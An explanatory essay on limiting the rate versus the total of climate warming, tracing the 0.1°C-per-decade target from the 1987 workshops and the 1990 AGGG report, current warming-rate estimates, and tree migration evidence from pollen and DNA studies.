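# Tolerable rates of climate warming derived from ecosystem adaptation, and their lessons for pacing AI

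## Limits on the speed of warming and limits on its total

Climate policy today relies almost entirely on limits on total warming. The best known is the Paris Agreement's limit of 1.5°C above late nineteenth-century temperatures. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, scientific advisers also proposed limiting how fast the world warms. They usually proposed a limit of 0.1°C per decade, mainly because forests, wetlands and coral reefs can move or adjust only so quickly. Warming too fast for them to keep up does harm that the same amount of slower warming might not. Limits on speed later dropped out of climate policy, but the choice between limiting how fast something changes and limiting how far it goes has come up again in proposals to pace the development of artificial intelligence.

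A **rate target** is a limit on how fast global mean temperature rises, in degrees Celsius per decade. A **level target** is a limit on total warming above the pre-industrial temperature, such as 2°C.

Suppose the world adopts both limits, 0.1°C per decade and 2°C in total. If it warms by 2°C in 50 years and then stops, it stays within the limit on the total but warms at 0.4°C per decade, four times the permitted rate. If the same warming is spread evenly over 200 years, it stays within both limits. If warming then continues at that slower rate for another century, the total reaches 3°C and exceeds its limit, although the rate never does.

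Neither limit implies the other, though a limit on the rate does restrict total warming over a fixed period. Warming at no more than *r* degrees per decade for *t* decades cannot add more than *r* × *t* degrees. A limit on total warming restricts the rate much less. A world that has already warmed by 1.4°C could warm by another 0.6°C in ten years and still be within a 2°C limit.

### Why speed might matter on its own

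The argument for limiting the rate of warming as well as the total is that living things respond slowly. Ecologists can describe this as an adaptation lag, the gap between the conditions a system is suited to and the conditions it now faces. Fast warming widens this gap more quickly than growth, seeding and migration can close it. If harm depended only on the final temperature, the 50-year and 200-year paths would end in the same harm, and a rate limit would only delay it.

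*The Ecological, Economic and Social Impacts of Climate Change*, a Commonwealth paper from about 1989, makes an early case for worrying more about the rate of climate change than its magnitude. Part of its argument is that changes in temperature and rainfall will help some countries economically and hurt others, so these effects may partly cancel out, while the costs of rapid change are likely to fall on everyone. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it explains why the speed of warming could deserve its own limit even if people disagreed about which climate was best.

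Trees are the standard example because a forest spreads only as its seeds land, sprout and grow up to bear seeds of their own, while birds and other animals can shift their ranges fairly quickly. The Commonwealth put the top speed in the historical record at about 2 km a year, even for trees with light, wind-blown seeds, and judged this too slow to keep up with warming of 1°C in 40 years (0.25°C per decade, close to the present rate). Soil can also limit how far forests spread. Much of the high Arctic might become warm enough for trees but stay treeless because the ground is waterlogged or the soil over the rock is too thin.

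For reefs and mangroves, the relevant rate is that of sea-level rise. In 1990 the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), an international panel of scientists, held that most coral reefs and natural wetlands could adapt if the sea rose by less than 20 mm per decade, according to Hare (2003), in *Assessment of Knowledge on Impacts of Climate Change*. The Commonwealth's figure for mangroves was 8 cm per century, or 8 mm per decade. The two figures cover different sets of ecosystems, but the gap between them suggests that such limits are imprecise. The sea has since risen faster than either limit, at an average of 3.84 mm a year from 2018 to 2025, or about 38 mm per decade, according to Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update of the main climate statistics.

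The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, took a similar view of ecosystems in its first report. Its 1990 *Policymakers Summary* describes the make-up of ecosystems and the distribution of species as particularly sensitive to the rate of change, but the evidence for this was thin. At the end of the last ice age, the North Atlantic region warmed sharply within about a century, and the simple tundra ecosystems of the time benefited. The IPCC reasoned that equally rapid warming could destabilise a more developed ecosystem. That may be right, but in the historical example the plants coped.

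Better evidence came in 2025, when Fastovich and his co-workers used fossil pollen covering 600,000 years to test whether vegetation had kept pace with climate changes on different timescales. Vegetation kept pace with slow swings, but its link to climate broke down when a full cycle took less than about 149 years. The University of Oxford's *Forests can't keep up* puts the lag at one to two centuries. Very roughly, then, forests could follow the 200-year path to 2°C but not the 50-year path.

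The pollen evidence supports the idea behind a rate target but doesn't provide a number for one. It shows how long a change must last for forests to follow it, but little about how many degrees they can absorb in that time. Forests may also lag behind the climate well before they are lost, because old trees can survive for a long time in a climate where their seedlings would fail. However, *Disturbance regimes drive widespread plant range disequilibrium in Europe alongside climate change* finds that European plants already lag behind the recent climate, with longer lags among species of closed-canopy habitats.

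### Article 2 of the climate convention

Governments wrote both ideas into the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which they adopted in May 1992 and which came into force in March 1994. Under Article 2 in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the ...". The world should reach that level within "a time-frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally to climate change", while food production stays safe and economic development can continue sustainably.

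The wording of the second sentence predates the treaty. Ministers meeting at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989 agreed on almost the same words, which appear in the UN General Assembly's *Protection of Global Climate for Present and Future Generations of Mankind* (1989). They applied the time frame to bringing emissions and sinks to a level the planet could bear, whereas the convention applied it to concentrations.

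Neither sentence contains a number. As Hare noted in 2003, the convention's own bodies had never tried to define "dangerous", and at a 1994 workshop in Fortaleza the IPCC's scientists repeated that they did not see this as their job. Others did try to define it, but they disagreed widely. Oppenheimer and Petsonk (2005), in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, reviewed specific examples of dangerous change and found that they implied limits from 1 to 4°C.

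Hare reads the second sentence as a set of tests. One picks an impact that would count as failure, such as a threat to food supplies, and works backwards to the concentrations and timing that would avoid it. On this reading, speed matters as much as level, and the IPCC (2007) also wrote of the "levels and rates" of change that might count as dangerous. On the condition about economic development, the IPCC pointed out that both warming and expensive emissions cuts can damage development. The same sentence can therefore be used to argue for slower action as well as for slower warming.

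Article 2 still does not set a target for the rate of warming. Its time frame applies to greenhouse gas concentrations, and temperature lags behind those because the oceans take decades or centuries to warm. The IPCC estimated in 1990 that the warming felt at any given time was only about 50 to 80 per cent of what the gases already in the air would eventually cause. "Adapt naturally" is also hard to apply as a test. In the same summary, the IPCC expected rapid change to benefit some species and drive others to extinction. Turning Article 2 into degrees per decade therefore requires deciding how many losses an ecosystem can take and still count as having adapted, which the treaty leaves open.

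### How fast the world is warming

Any statement about the speed of warming needs an **averaging period**, the number of years over which the trend is measured. El Niño temporarily warms the world by releasing heat from the Pacific, and large volcanic eruptions temporarily cool it. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2022 was 0.06°C below the underlying human-caused warming and 2024 was 0.15°C above it. A line drawn between those two years would give a rate of about 1.3°C per decade, which is far too high. Longer periods smooth out these swings and lower the highest recorded rate, but a 30-year average takes a long time to register a change.

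Even ten years is a short period for measuring the rate of warming. The linear trend in observed temperatures fell from 0.37°C per decade over 2010–2019 to 0.30°C over 2016–2025. Forster and colleagues therefore put more weight on human-induced warming, the part of the rise that they attribute to human activity. Its ten-year trend barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27°C per decade.

On that measure the world had warmed by 1.37°C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C. The observed total was 1.39°C. The same measure put the rate of warming at 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. Forster and colleagues attribute this rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and a fall in air pollution, whose fine particles used to mask some of the warming by reflecting sunlight. These figures are global averages. Land, where forests grow, was 1.81°C warmer over 2016–2025 than in 1850–1900, while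 the ocean was 1.03°C warmer.

Some researchers put the current rate higher. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from five temperature records, then tested whether warming since 1970 fits a single steady trend plus noise. The adjusted data rule out a steady trend with over 98 per cent confidence, but the unadjusted data do not rule it out at the usual 95 per cent level.

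The estimated acceleration depends on the shape of the line fitted to the data. A line with a single bend changes slope in 2013 or 2014 and then rises by 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade, depending on the temperature record. A smooth curve through the same data ends with a rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade. Foster and Rahmstorf say that both cannot be right. They prefer the bent line because it agrees better with simple ten-year trends, but they acknowledge that their adjusted figures may still include some of the El Niño heat of 2023 and 2024.

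| What the estimate measures | Period | °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Human-induced warming (Forster and colleagues) | 2010–2019 | 0.26 |
| Human-induced warming (Forster and colleagues) | 2016–2025 | 0.27 |
| Observed warming (Forster and colleagues) | 2010–2019 | 0.37 |
| Observed warming (Forster and colleagues) | 2016–2025 | 0.30 |
| Natural factors removed, line with one bend (Foster and Rahmstorf) | since 2013–14 | 0.34–0.42 |
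| Natural factors removed, smooth curve (Foster and Rahmstorf) | at the end of 2024 | 0.25–0.29 |

Foster told Carbon Brief, in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, that climate scientists have many opinions about the present rate but agree that it is higher than before. For judging policy, 0.27°C per decade is probably the best single figure, since it includes only the warming that people can do something about. But a tree is exposed to all the observed warming, whatever its cause. Anyone who sets a rate target has to choose one of these measures and an averaging period, and at present that choice can change the result by a third or more.

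All of these figures lie in the range that the IPCC projected in 1990 for a world that did little or nothing to limit its emissions. The IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade over the following century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, and described this as faster than anything in the past 10,000 years. The same projection put the world about 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature by 2025, which is about 0.6°C more than actually happened. The total is lower than projected because warming ran at only about 0.2°C per decade from the 1970s until roughly a decade ago, and has only since risen to the projected average.

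The IPCC also examined three scenarios with progressively tighter controls on emissions, which gave warming of about 0.2°C, just above 0.1°C, and about 0.1°C per decade. Even the strictest scenario would therefore only just have met a target of 0.1°C per decade. Holding emissions at their 1990 level would have meant about 0.2°C per decade for the first few decades. Emissions rose instead, and the world has been warming at least twice as fast as that target since before anyone proposed it. Total warming is still below the 2°C target. Human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and would reach 2°C in the late 2040s if it continued at 0.27°C per decade.

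## How the figure of 0.1°C per decade was reached

The limit of 0.1°C per decade came out of two workshops in autumn 1987. About fifty scientists and technical experts from eleven countries met in Villach, Austria, from 28 September to 2 October to discuss how rising greenhouse gas concentrations would affect different parts of the world. A smaller meeting on policy followed in Bellagio, Italy, from 9 to 13 November. Jaeger (1988) summarised both meetings in *Developing policies for responding to climatic change*. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) adopted the same figure in its 1990 report, alongside limits on total warming and sea-level rise.

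### The workshops of 1987

The workshops grew out of a conference at Villach in October 1985. Scientists already had a rough idea of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The participants were struck by a new estimate that the other greenhouse gases together mattered as much as carbon dioxide. Counting them all brought the equivalent of a doubling forward from the later part of the twenty-first century to about 2030. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, finds little evidence that scientific opinion on the amount of warming changed at Villach. But the warming was now expected within decades, which may be why its speed became a concern in itself.

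In July 1986 the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the AGGG to follow up the conference. Each body nominated two of the group's six members. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) quotes one member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, as saying later that he had been ambivalent about the group "because it had no money and no muscle". Another member, Gordon Goodman, ran the Beijer Institute in Stockholm and persuaded the Rockefeller Brothers Fund to pay for the two workshops. He organised them with George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center and Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund. Many of the AGGG's members were too busy to have much say in them. Agrawala stresses that the recommendations did not come from the officially mandated group, even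 though the workshops carried its name.

The organisers wanted to give governments something to measure their policies against. The Bellagio meeting included officials from the environment departments of the United States and the Netherlands and from the cabinet offices of Sweden and Germany, and a member of the Commonwealth Secretariat. The participants recommended long-term environmental targets, such as a maximum rate of warming or sea-level rise, which experts could translate into limits on emissions. They wanted to base these targets on "historic rates of change of temperature or sea level" and on the expected consequences for ecosystems and society.

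Franz reports that the figure of 0.1°C per decade rested mainly on ecological adaptation. It originated with a group of scientists concerned with how fast particular tree species could migrate. Evidence on how well countries could cope with rising seas supported it, and Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer, contributed his country's experience. The Bellagio meeting proposed a maximum sea-level rise of between 20 and 50 mm per decade.

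The participants also estimated what their targets would require. To hold warming to 0.2°C per decade, emissions of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide would have to fall by 50 to 66 per cent, which they thought existing technology could achieve. To hold it to 0.1°C per decade, carbon dioxide emissions would also have to fall by up to 66 per cent. They listed several ways to do this, including improving energy efficiency, reversing deforestation and disposing of carbon dioxide in the deep ocean, but concluded that the lower rate could not be reached without significant cuts in fossil fuel use.

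That choice rested on papers that twenty scientists, economists and policy experts had written for the Villach workshop. Other researchers reviewed the papers only afterwards, and *Climatic Change* published them in 1989.

### Toronto, Bonn and Noordwijk

The workshops' conclusions reached a much larger audience in June 1988, when more than 300 delegates from 46 countries met in Toronto. Jill Jaeger, who had summarised the workshops, also wrote the background paper. In its closing statement, the World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere (1988) warned that climate change in the next century could be substantially faster and larger than anything in the last 5,000 years, and so disruptive that no country was likely to benefit overall.

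The conference's main goal, however, was to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent by 2005. Franz attributes this figure partly to pressure from environmental organisations and partly to the energy working group, which added a 10 per cent saving from efficiency to 10 per cent from changes in energy supply. The figure was an estimate of what seemed feasible, far below the 66 per cent cut that the workshops had linked to 0.1°C per decade.

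In West Germany, a parliamentary inquiry known as the Enquete Commission worked from a limit on total warming. It issued a first interim report on protecting the atmosphere in 1988, three years after the German Physical Society had warned of a "climate catastrophe". By 1989 it was proposing an 80 per cent cut in fossil fuel use by 2050 to avoid warming of one to two degrees, according to *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*. That cut was even deeper than the workshops had proposed, but it gives little support for a rate of 0.1°C per decade because it was not based on a limit to the rate of warming. Florentin Krause, Wilfrid Bach and Jonathan Koomey also started from total warming in *Energy Policy in the Greenhouse* (1989) and worked back to the amount of fossil carbon that the world could still burn.

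The Dutch government gave the idea its clearest political backing. Partly because of the workshops, it wanted governments to keep climate change within "tolerable limits". At the Noordwijk conference in November 1989, it persuaded most of the other delegations to ask the IPCC for options for doing this, but the ministers put off deciding what the limits should be.

### The AGGG report

*Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990) collects the contributions of one of the AGGG's working groups. The contributors drafted their chapters, then met several additional reviewers in Rotterdam from 25 to 27 April 1990. There the participants examined the results, reached a consensus on the targets and wrote the executive summary. The chapters were revised after the meeting, so the participants settled the numbers in three days on the basis of drafts.

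Rijsberman later told DeSmog (2022), a climate news site, that the workshop was "a small affair" of some 25 prominent scientists. The most heated debate he remembered was about whether to combine all greenhouse gases into a single measure, now known as CO2 equivalent. By his account, the temperature limits were less contentious. The consensus shows which figures the participants were willing to recommend, but not how widely their own estimates varied before they met.

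Hare gives the fullest later account of the report, and DeSmog quotes its wording on total warming. According to these accounts, the AGGG proposed five limits.

| What the limit applies to | Limit | The AGGG's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of warming | 0.1°C per decade | Faster warming brings a rapidly increasing risk of significant ecosystem damage |
| Total warming, lower limit | 1°C above pre-industrial | Further warming may cause sudden and extensive ecosystem damage |
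| Total warming, upper limit | 2°C above pre-industrial | Further warming brings a rapidly increasing risk of grave ecosystem damage |
| Rate of sea-level rise | 20 mm per decade | Most vulnerable wetlands and reefs can adapt to a slower rise |
| Total sea-level rise | 50 cm above 1990 | Could prevent the complete destruction of island nations, though storms would do much more damage |

The two limits on total warming marked different levels of risk. Beyond 1°C, the AGGG thought that ecosystems might respond in "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear" ways, so a little more warming could do disproportionate damage. Beyond 2°C, it expected the risk of such responses to rise quickly. Both limits applied to committed warming, which includes warming still to come from gases already in the air. Rijsberman recalled that the group thought unavoidable emissions would probably take the world past 1°C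 anyway, which left 2°C as the more realistic limit.

The 1987 workshops first set the limit on the rate of warming, based on the expected responses of forests and coastlines. The limits on total warming came after a broader review that included coral reefs. Oppenheimer, who had helped to organise the workshops, gives this order of events in his later history of Article 2.

The Toronto conference put the warming of the previous century at 0.5°C. From that starting point, warming of 0.1°C per decade from 1990 would have reached 1°C in about 2040 and 2°C in about 2140. Counting committed warming would bring both dates forward. At 20 mm per decade, the sea would have taken 250 years to rise by 50 cm. For a government that accepted 2°C as its ceiling, the limits on speed would therefore have been more pressing for several decades, while the 1°C limit would have become pressing much sooner.

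Both limits on speed were also strict by the standards of the time. Without controls on emissions, the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C and a sea-level rise of about 60 mm per decade, so the AGGG proposed to allow only a third of each. For sea level, it chose the strict end of the Bellagio range. The other end, 50 mm per decade, would hardly have restricted the projected rise.

The report appeared on 1 December 1990 as one of four volumes that the Stockholm Environment Institute offered as supporting material for the IPCC's work. The IPCC had already published its first assessment, and Agrawala judges that this assessment overshadowed the four volumes.

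Vellinga and Swart, who were both closely involved in the work, continued to argue for long-term goals. In *The greenhouse marathon* (1991), they compared limiting climate change to a race lasting more than forty years, for which the world would need "a goal, a route and a good start". They had first presented the argument at the Second World Climate Conference in 1990. *The greenhouse marathon* draws its goal from the Noordwijk declaration, which called for giving ecosystems time to adapt naturally. It also cites the AGGG report and the Enquete Commission.

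These documents came from overlapping groups of people, so they should not be counted as separate confirmations of the same limit. Vellinga took part in the 1987 workshops, and a library catalogue lists him and Goodman as contributors to the AGGG report, which Swart co-edited. Jaeger helped to plan the workshops, summarised them and then wrote the background paper for Toronto. There is little sign that any of these people derived the 0.1°C figure afresh after 1987.

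### Past warming as a yardstick

Hare describes two arguments behind the AGGG's limits. One is based on evidence about ecosystems, such as how fast trees can migrate. The other is a comparison with "normal climatic changes" of the past, mainly those of the Holocene, the fairly stable period since the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. The comparison is useful because it doesn't require knowing how a particular species will respond to warming. It assumes that rates of change today's ecosystems have already survived are reasonably safe, and that faster rates are risky.

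The economist William Nordhaus had applied the same reasoning to total warming in the 1970s. He suggested keeping the effects of carbon dioxide "within the normal range of long-term variation", and put the edge of that range at about 2°C. He also called his proposed standards "deeply unsatisfactory", and wasn't sure he had even judged the desirable direction of change correctly.

Rates pose an extra difficulty because the highest natural rate depends heavily on the averaging period. The table shows this dependence in Hare's figures for past warming and compares them with Forster and colleagues' estimates of human-induced warming.

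| Warming | Averaging period | °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| End of the last ice age (Hare) | thousands of years | about 0.01 |
| Fastest century of the last millennium (Hare) | 100 years | below 0.1 |
| Fastest 30 years of the last millennium (Hare) | 30 years | up to 0.2 |
| Human-induced, late nineteenth century to 2025 | about 150 years | 0.09 |
| Human-induced, 2016–2025 | 10 years | 0.27 |

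The AGGG's limit is ten times the average rate of warming at the end of the ice age. It is slightly above the rate of the fastest century in the last thousand years, but half the rate of the fastest 30 years. Someone basing a limit on natural precedent could have defended any of these rates, and the highest is twenty times the lowest.

The 30-year figure may not describe natural warming. The world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s, so any record of the last thousand years that runs up to the present will contain a rate that high, whatever happened in earlier centuries. A measure of natural change has to exclude the industrial period.

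Longer periods give lower rates because temperatures go down as well as up. If the world warms by 0.3°C over 30 years and then cools by 0.3°C over the next 30, the rate is 0.1°C per decade over the first half and zero over the whole. A simple statistical model in which temperature changes at random, with each year's change independent of the last, gives a rough idea of how strong this effect can be. The typical change over *T* years grows in proportion to √*T*, so the typical rate falls in proportion to 1/√*T*. In this model, a typical rate of 0.2°C per decade over 30 years corresponds to about 0.11°C per decade over 100 years and 0.011°C per decade over 10,000 years.

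These predictions are surprisingly close to Hare's figures. The match may be partly luck, since the real climate is not a random walk and slow changes in the Earth's orbit helped to end the ice age. Still, the averaging period alone could explain most of the difference between the natural rates in the table, even if the climate was always able to change equally fast.

In *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record* (2015), David Kemp, Kilian Eichenseer and Wolfgang Kiessling found a similar pattern in the geological record. They compared marked temperature changes measured over periods from about a hundred years to more than ten million. The longer the period, the lower the rate, roughly following a power law (the rate varies with the period raised to a fixed negative power). A long interval blends bursts of warming with pauses and reversals.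 A sediment core with one sample every 500 years cannot reveal a burst that lasted 50. The climate may therefore have changed much faster at times than the record suggests.

Present change can still be unusual when compared with past change over equal periods. In 2019 Philip Gingerich made this kind of correction for carbon emissions, comparing modern emissions with the release of carbon that began the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a major natural warming about 56 million years ago. Over equal periods, the modern emissions were still nine to ten times faster. Such comparisons can help judge whether today's changes are exceptional, but finding the rate at which serious harm begins is harder.

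The averaging period matters just as much for deciding whether the world has met the AGGG's limit. Human-induced warming has averaged 0.09°C per decade over the roughly 150 years since the late nineteenth century, which is just within the limit. Over the last ten years, the rate was nearly three times the limit. Franz, Agrawala and Hare all report the limit of 0.1°C per decade without an averaging period. An intergovernmental agreement would have needed to specify one, because a country under pressure to cut its emissions would have had a strong reason to argue for a long period.

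The rate judged tolerable also depended partly on which past changes counted as normal. According to Hare, the AGGG left out the abrupt changes at the end of the last ice age. This was a sensible precaution, because sudden upheavals are a poor guide to what ecosystems can safely bear, but it removed some of the fastest natural changes from the record before the comparison.

A limit based on past climate changes could be too lax for today's ecosystems. Species that survived earlier warming could spread across land without farms and cities in the way. Hare also cites estimates that human pressures are already driving species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the usual rate. The limit could instead be too strict if the record misses fast changes that did little harm.

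### Calculation and judgement

Some of the steps behind the AGGG's proposal were calculations. Participants in the 1987 workshops used scenarios of future warming to estimate the emissions cuts each rate would require. Converting the speed at which trees migrate into degrees per decade is also a calculation, once there are agreed figures for that speed and for the distance between temperature zones.

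The participants chose the limit by expert judgement. They had to decide how much damage was tolerable, whether forests and coastlines could stand for natural systems in general, and whether one global figure could protect regions that were warming at very different speeds. Setting the limits of 1°C and 2°C, and choosing 20 mm per decade over 50, required the same kind of judgement. A phrase like "rapidly increasing risk" indicates that danger grows beyond a limit, but not how large it is on either side. Rijsberman and Swart's report openly described the weakness of the underlying science, calling the estimates then available "simple extrapolations of linear representations" of a system full of surprises.

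Agrawala makes two objections to the workshops' limits. He accepts that particular ecosystems may have thresholds, but he thought the scientific basis for general thresholds across a whole range of natural and social systems was still questionable in 1997. He also argues that calling a rate of change "tolerable" or "dangerous" is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make. His first objection seems right if 0.1°C per decade is meant to mark a sharp boundary, although a rough guide needs less support. The second matters less because the limits were a recommendation that governments were free to reject, and the delegates at Toronto did choose a different goal.

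The participants at Bellagio knew how uncertain the science was, but they expected most responses to come too late if governments waited for it to settle. Rijsberman and Swart's report similarly treated uncertainty as a reason to review the targets regularly, not to do without them. This is a good argument for adopting a provisional limit, but it supports the 0.2°C per decade that the WBGU proposed in 1995 equally well. The case for the stricter limit of 0.1°C therefore has to come from the evidence on trees.

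## From the migration speed of trees to degrees per decade

A tree species migrates when its seeds take root beyond the edge of the forest. Its **migration rate** is the speed at which its range spreads this way, in metres or kilometres per year. If a species must stay in the same climate to survive, its migration rate limits how much warming it can tolerate per decade. Calculating that limit from the migration rate requires two more numbers.

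### The conversion

One of these numbers is the distance that temperature zones move when the local climate warms by 1°C. The other is the ratio of local to global warming, which matters because a rate target applies to the global average, while trees grow on land, which warms faster than the sea. The fastest global warming that a species can follow is then

*R* = *v* / (*d* × *k*)

where *R* is in °C per decade, *v* is the migration rate in kilometres per decade, *d* is the distance in kilometres per °C, and *k* is the ratio of local to global warming.

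Suppose *d* is 150 km and *k* is 1.5. Each degree of global warming then moves the temperature zones 225 km. A species that spreads 0.4 km a year covers 4 km in a decade, so it can keep up with global warming of about 0.02°C per decade (4/225).

| Migration rate (km per year) | Local warming it can follow (°C per decade) | Global warming it can follow (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
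| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

These round numbers are illustrative and don't reconstruct what the participants at Villach and Bellagio wrote down in 1987. They imply that only the fastest trees could roughly keep up with warming at the limit of 0.1°C per decade. A species would have to spread by 2.25 km a year, slightly more than the 2 km that the Commonwealth gave as the top speed in the historical record. If each degree of global warming moved the zones by 200 km instead of 225, a species spreading by 2 km a year could keep up with exactly 0.1°C per decade. That match may be a coincidence, although it would fit Franz's account of where the 0.1°C limit came from. At the present rate of 0.27°C per decade, a species would need to spread by about 6 km a year.

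A species that moves too slowly doesn't die out at once. Under warming of 0.1°C per decade, a species that spreads by 0.4 km a year falls behind by 1.85 km a year. After a century its range is 185 km behind, in a climate about 1.2°C warmer than the one it started in. Many trees could probably survive that, but fewer would survive the 3.7°C that would build up over three centuries. A tolerable rate therefore depends partly on how long the warming lasts, so the AGGG set limits on total warming as well.

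### Migration rates in the pollen record

Most of the evidence on migration rates comes from pollen in lake mud, which settles in layers, each holding pollen from plants that grew nearby at the time. Researchers date the layers, note when a tree's pollen becomes common at each lake, and draw the edge of its range at successive dates. They then divide the distance between two edges by the time between them to get the migration rate.

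Margaret Davis mapped the spread of trees across eastern North America from fossil pollen in 1981, as did Paul and Hazel Delcourt in 1987. *Molecular Indicators of Tree Migration Capacity under Rapid Climate Change* (McLachlan, Clark and Manos, 2005) reports that maple and beech spread 172 to 214 m a year on these maps as the ice retreated. Brian Huntley and John Birks published an atlas of European pollen maps in 1983. *Reid's Paradox of Rapid Plant Migration* (Clark, Fastie and colleagues, 1998) draws on this and similar work to give a usual range of 150 to 500 m a year for the two continents. The highest figure for eastern North America is about 1 km a year, according to *Plant Migration and Climate Change* (Pitelka, 1997).

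At 225 km per degree, trees migrating at the usual speeds could keep up with global warming of 0.007 to 0.02°C per decade, and at 1 km a year they could keep up with 0.04°C. If these were the highest speeds trees could reach, they would support a much stricter limit than 0.1°C per decade.

But trees may be able to move faster. Hare puts the average warming at the end of the ice age at about 0.01°C per decade. By the same conversion, that would have moved the temperature zones by 225 m a year, close to the speeds that Davis and the Delcourts found. The trees may have just kept pace with a slowly warming climate. If so, the speeds in the pollen record are only a lower limit on how fast trees can move. Pitelka also notes that a species should spread faster once it has outlying populations, but the trees slowed down in the later part of the present warm period. Something other than their ability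 to disperse may have held them back, such as the pace of climate change.

In *Natural terrestrial ecosystems*, their 1990 review for the IPCC, Westman, Peters and colleagues concluded that fossil evidence of past migrations might show how species disperse, but not how fast they would do so in future. They expected warming 15 to 40 times faster than past natural changes, combined with pollution and other pressures that had no parallel in the past. Their review mostly used climate scenarios from the 1987 Villach workshop.

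### Reid's paradox

Even the speeds in the pollen record are hard to explain. In 1899 Clement Reid considered how oaks had returned to northern Britain after the ice age, a distance of about 600 miles. Most acorns land close to the parent tree. Reid estimated that without outside help the spread would take "something like a million years", which is about a metre a year. The oaks took roughly 10,000 years. Ecologists call this mismatch Reid's paradox.

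In 1951 John Skellam put the problem into an equation. If seeds scatter around each tree in a bell curve, the edge of the forest advances at a steady speed. After *n* generations it has moved a distance

*X* = *D* × *n* × √(ln *R*₀)

where *D* measures how far seeds typically travel and *R*₀ is the number of seeds a tree produces in its lifetime. Skellam assumed 10 million seeds per tree, 300 generations and a journey of 1,000 km. The square root is then about 4, so *D* has to be about 830 m. Acorns don't normally travel anywhere near that far. Skellam concluded, as Reid had, that birds must have carried some of them.

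Later work showed that a species can spread quickly even if its seeds travel only a short distance on average, provided that a few go very far. Clark and colleagues compared patterns in which the density of seeds at a distance *x* from the parent falls in proportion to exp(−(*x*/*α*)^*c*), where *α* sets the scale. With *c* = 2 this is the bell curve, and lower values of *c* put more seeds at great distances. For the same average distance, practically no seed lands more than ten times that distance away with *c* = 2, but about one in 22,000 does with *c* = 1, and about one in 260 with *c* = ½. These seeds can start new stands far ahead of the main forest, which then produce seeds of their own. When *c* is below 1, the advance keeps speeding up.

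In *Why Trees Migrate So Fast* (1998), James Clark combined this kind of model with field measurements of seed dispersal and found that trees could have spread as fast as the pollen suggested. Outlying stands sometimes existed well ahead of the main forest. Pitelka describes spruce wood about 8,000 years old from the mountains of western Sweden. Judging by pollen alone, spruce arrived there more than 5,000 years later.

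Modern invasions can follow the same pattern. Cheatgrass, a Eurasian species, reached western North America in the 1880s. By 1920 it had more than fifty separate footholds but still covered little ground. Over roughly the next ten years it spread across most of its present range of about 200,000 square kilometres. Cheatgrass seeds every year, so its speed is not a good basis for estimating an oak's, but its history shows that early measurements of spread can be very misleading.

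It is difficult to base a rate target on the maximum migration speed of trees. Clark and colleagues point out that a maximum may not exist, and that if it does, it depends on rare seeds that researchers hardly ever observe. Models can estimate a speed, but the estimate depends on their assumptions. *Are Plant Species Able to Keep Pace with the Rapidly Changing Climate?* (2013) found that the plants it modelled could have followed post-glacial shifts of up to 870 m a year at the edges of their ranges, but it assumed high rates of reproduction, which made the migration rates optimistic.

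### Trees that survived near the ice

Another possible answer to Reid's paradox is that the trees didn't travel as far as the pollen maps suggest. Small, scattered populations leave too little pollen to show up in lake mud. If some trees survived the ice age well north of the main forests, their descendants had less ground to cover, and the speeds calculated from pollen are too high.

McLachlan and colleagues tested this with DNA from chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Most flowering plants inherit this DNA only from the mother, so it travels with seeds, not pollen. It also mutates so slowly that today's variants almost certainly date from before the forests spread north. If a variant now grows on land ice once covered, the southern end of its current range is probably as far south as its ancestors lived during the ice age.

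The researchers sequenced DNA from 130 red maples and 122 American beeches across eastern North America. Most of the red maples north of the old ice margin belonged to lineages that don't occur south of 34°N, whereas the pollen maps had placed the main ice-age populations further south. Both species may have survived within 500 km of the ice sheet. The resulting migration rates were below 100 m a year, though this was a lower estimate because it assumed that the northern trees' ancestors had lived right at the edge of the ice. Clark, one of the researchers, had earlier helped to explain how trees could spread so fast, but this study suggested that they may not have done so.

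DNA studies in Europe and Japan had mostly agreed with the pollen maps. But Feurdean, Bhagwat and colleagues (2013), in *Tree Migration-Rates*, found a similar problem in Europe using fossil remains such as wood and seeds, which are better evidence than pollen that a tree grew at a site. For eight kinds of tree, they divided the distance to the present northern limit by the time the tree took to reach it. The rates were 115 to 540 m a year when they measured from the traditional refuges in southern Europe, and 60 to 260 m a year when they measured from the most northerly fossils about 18,000 years old.

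| Tree | From southern refuges | From northern refuges | Modelled for this century | Modelled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 540 | 260 | 278 | 450 |
| Pine | 360 | 195 | 89 | 210 |
| Spruce | 385 | 70 | 11 | 36 |
| Oak | 220 | 165 | 4 | 18 |
| Beech | 130 | 90 | 1 | 21 |

*Migration rates in metres per year, from Feurdean and colleagues. The modelled maximum assumes ideal temperatures and weak competition.*

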